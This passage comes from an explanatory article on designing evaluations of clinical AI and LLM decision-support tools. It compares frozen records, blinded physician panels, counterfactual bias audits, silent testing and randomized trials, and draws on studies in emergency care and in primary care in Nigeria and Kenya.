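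The reference standard still depended on the file, because the two physicians who scored the lists had earlier settled each patient's final diagnosis by reading the whole record, including follow-up visits. The scoring was partly subjective, since the two gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before they discussed their differences. Because the hospital had admitted every patient, the study can't show how often o1 would raise a false alarm about someone with a harmless complaint.

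In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro praised the paper but objected to a press release that said the model had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. The task was to give a second opinion on paper, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly say that emergency doctors mostly have to decide which patients are most urgent, what to do immediately and whom to admit, and that they can often do this without the exact diagnosis.

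Researchers who freeze a file at several points must also decide whether to show the model its own earlier answers. Zeng and Zhang studied this choice using 6,580 snapshots from 2,000 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. For patients who later needed a ventilator, every snapshot came from before that point. When Qwen3-8B saw its previous estimate of the risk, its new estimate was further from the truth in 46% of reassessments and closer in 30%. All eight models they tested showed the same tendency, though the average error rose by only 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. A test that treats each snapshot as a new case may therefore slightly overstate how well a system would do if it followed a patient through a whole stay.

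### A second score from arrival information

Once researchers have a case, they can run the model again with only the arrival information and report both scores. This takes little extra work and can change the conclusion. In the Boston data, o1 and Physician 1 scored about the same at admission, but their scores differed by 12 percentage points at triage, when a suggestion could still affect which tests the patient gets.

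The second score matters even more when the full case comes from a discharge summary, as Zhu and colleagues' audit showed. This score makes the problem visible but does not remove it, and an error in the final diagnosis affects both scores.

### A panel that doesn't know the outcome

The next remedy, which takes doctors' time, is to have several physicians read the frozen file without knowing how the case ended and write down what they would suspect and do. Their answers become the standard for judging the AI system's early diagnostic suggestions.

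Suppose five emergency physicians read the invented woman's 22:00 note and list the conditions they would want to rule out. All five list appendicitis, four list ectopic pregnancy and two list an ovarian cyst. A system that answers only "appendicitis" gets full marks when scored against the final diagnosis, but it matches only 5 of the panel's 11 votes. A system that also lists ectopic pregnancy matches 9. Scoring against the panel's lists gives the second system credit for a concern that was reasonable on Monday night, although the pregnancy test later came back negative. This method avoids hindsight as long as the text the panel reads contains none.

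A panel is a poor way to establish what disease the patient had. From the triage information, the two physicians in the Boston study listed the right diagnosis, or something close, in only 50% and 55% of cases. If researchers had used their lists as the correct answers, they would often have marked a correct model wrong. Their accuracy also differed by about nine percentage points after they read the same emergency notes, so one physician is not enough.

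### Changing one detail

Researchers can also change one detail in a real record and see whether the model's answer changes. Computing time is cheap enough to repeat this thousands of times, but clinicians must choose the details and decide how each change should affect the answer.

UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how a team at the Dallas medical center used this method to study stigma in emergency triage. The researchers took records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess and paired patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, but only one of whom later got seriously worse. Three open LLMs chose which patient should have priority, and with neutral information they picked the right one well above chance. The researchers then added details such as psychiatric history, drug use or frequent visits.

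*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes 221,556 comparisons of two patients, which tested 18 kinds of added detail. Describing the sicker patient as a frequent visitor made the models switch to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the worst results among the models and hospitals, and the effects varied a lot. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful change.

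Many tests of bias show only that an answer changed. In this study, the researchers knew which patient had got worse, so they could also tell whether the change made the answer less accurate.

They also compared neutral and stigmatizing descriptions, and the stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some pairs differ in facts as well as tone, such as "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". A patient who injected heroin today has different medical risks from one who is stable on treatment, so a model could reasonably respond to the facts as well as the wording. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would need two descriptions of the same fact.

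The direction of an error also matters, because rating a patient as too urgent has different consequences from rating them as not urgent enough. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) therefore reports separately how often a changed descriptor causes each error. If a detail caused ten errors in each direction, the average would show no effect, but ten patients would wait too long.

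Other details should change the answer. Zeng and Zhang made the breathing data in each intensive care file look worse or better and kept the rest the same. Qwen3-8B's estimate of the risk rose by 16 to 45 percentage points when the data got worse and fell by 12 to 26 points when they improved, moving in the right direction at least 87% of the time. Yet its AUROC on the unaltered files was only 0.545, barely better than guessing, so a model that responds correctly to such changes may still be bad at identifying which patients are in danger.

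The method could also measure some of the leaks in archived cases. Researchers could add an order for an abdominal CT scan to the invented woman's file, without a result, and see how much more often a model answers "appendicitis". They would not need a reference diagnosis, because they would compare the model's answers with each other. But the method cannot restore patients or findings that are missing from the records, and an altered file no longer describes a real patient.

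### Silent testing on arriving patients

In a silent test, the system receives each new patient's data as they arrive and records its answer and the time. Nobody treating the patient sees the answer. The researchers decide in advance how to score the answer, then wait to find out what was wrong with the patient.

Silent testing prevents later text from leaking into the case, because nobody has written it yet. Researchers also can't select cases by outcome, and if they include everyone who arrives, they keep the patients whom archived benchmarks leave out. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model this way. But the system can still see the doctors' orders, and researchers can't learn from silent testing whether anyone would follow the advice or benefit from it.

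A study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, comes close to this design. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and drafted a care plan. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. Neither version affected the patient's care. A physician then examined the patient independently, provided the treatment, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

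The study covered 660 visits in early 2025. After reading the LLM's comments, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But physicians who had examined the same patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revised plans were less than one percentage point better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans omitted a needed drug slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

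The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not the physician had ordered them. This reduces verification bias, which the results show can be serious. Of the patients eligible for the anaemia test, 10.9% had an abnormal result, but the physicians' test orders would have missed about nine in ten of them. The LLM didn't help to find these patients. Nearly all the extra tests it led health workers to order for anaemia and urinary infection were for patients who turned out not to have the condition.

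### Testing the system in care

Only a test in real care can show whether patients do better. Random assignment helps because it tends to balance the groups even on unrecorded factors, such as frailty, that can bias a study of past treatment.

The largest such trial of an LLM described here took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a private company in Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. This tool used GPT-4o to check the notes as the officer typed and to suggest changes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

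The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. This comparison is slightly misleading because the two groups of officers worked in different mixes of clinics. At one clinic, for example, the AI group saw 329 patients and the control group saw 24. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, although a modest one remains possible.

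Thirty-three serious adverse events occurred during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Experts checked 1,000 pieces of advice that the tool had given with its most serious alerts and rated 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

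Other tests during patient care also had mixed results. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had SHAKED, a system that combines several LLMs, and a parallel unit didn't. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and the share of doctors using the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. A test on archived cases would miss this decline in use because it scores every answer, whether or not a tired doctor would have read it.

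Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI triage tool in an emergency department. Cheng (2026) reports in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* that nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately with the tool, and that patients moved through the department faster.

A controlled trial can also use written cases instead of patients, which is cheaper. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with either Prof. Valmed, a certified AI system, or ordinary search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% in the AI group and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the search group. Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the AI with an improvement of 11 percentage points. The AI did save time, as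 its users took 94 seconds per case instead of 206.

Trials also have faults. They take so long that newer models often replace the tested one before the results appear, as happened with GPT-4o. Trials with short follow-up may miss slow effects, and the Kenyan trial followed patients for only two weeks. Clinics that are already well run may also leave little room for improvement. Agweyu and colleagues suspect that Penda's regular audits had this effect.

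### Judging the same system from records and from patients

Few systems have both kinds of result, but the Nigerian and Kenyan tools do.

| System | Judged from the written record | Judged with knowledge of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| LLM feedback in Kano, 59 selected patients | Academic physicians found errors in 16 percentage points fewer plans after the LLM's comments | Physicians who had examined these patients found errors in 4 percentage points fewer, which could be chance |
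| AI Consult in Kenya | In the trial, the odds that reviewers considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI | No clear difference in treatment failure |

An earlier study of AI Consult, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), also relied on the written record. It reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The later trial confirmed the improvement in the notes but could not confirm better patient outcomes.

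One explanation is that these tools mainly improve the notes. Both tools check the health worker's notes and flag what is missing, so the record can get better even when the care doesn't. Abaluck and colleagues note that a reviewer with only the notes can check whether a plan fits the recorded facts, but not whether the health worker missed something or left it out of the notes.

The reviewers could also be right. In Kano, much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians expected more benefit from the extra treatment that the LLM recommended for these patients. These physicians had more training than those at the clinics, and treatment for high blood pressure prevents harm over years, not days. Agweyu and colleagues likewise consider the better notes strong evidence of better care, which a larger or longer trial might show. But until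 such a trial exists, a gain that appears only in the notes is weak evidence that patients are better off.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

The main guideline for reporting studies of diagnostic tests is a checklist called STARD. Under its 2015 version, researchers should define their reference standard and explain why they chose it. They should also report whether the people who applied that standard knew the results of the test under study, and whether the people who ran the test knew the reference diagnosis.

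The timing items in the STARD checklist cover whether the researchers planned the data collection before or after the tests took place, how much time passed between the test and the reference standard, and whether the patient received treatment in between. STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the checklist to AI systems and adds items on the datasets, the evaluation of the system and its fairness to different groups.

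In the invented woman's case, a researcher following these rules would report that the reference standard was the surgeon's finding on Tuesday morning, several hours after the information given to the model. Stating that a junior doctor wrote the history on Thursday would also help, because the date of the symptoms alone would not show this.

A reporting guideline can make such a fault visible but can't prevent it, since a study could report every item and still test a model on discharge summaries. Advice on study design also helps. Fazilati and colleagues, for example, recommend keeping all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set, and testing models on patients from a later period than the training patients.

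### Which design deals with which fault

In this table, "partly" means the design reduces the fault, shows how large it is, or removes it only under certain conditions. For instance, a silent test deals with errors in the final diagnosis only if the researchers arrange their own tests or follow-up, as those in the Nigerian study did.

| Design | Later text in the case | Hindsight in judging decisions | Errors in the final diagnosis | Missing patients | Unknown effect on patients |
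|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen record | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Second score from arrival information | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Panel that doesn't know the outcome | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| One changed detail | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Silent test on arriving patients | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Randomized trial in care | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
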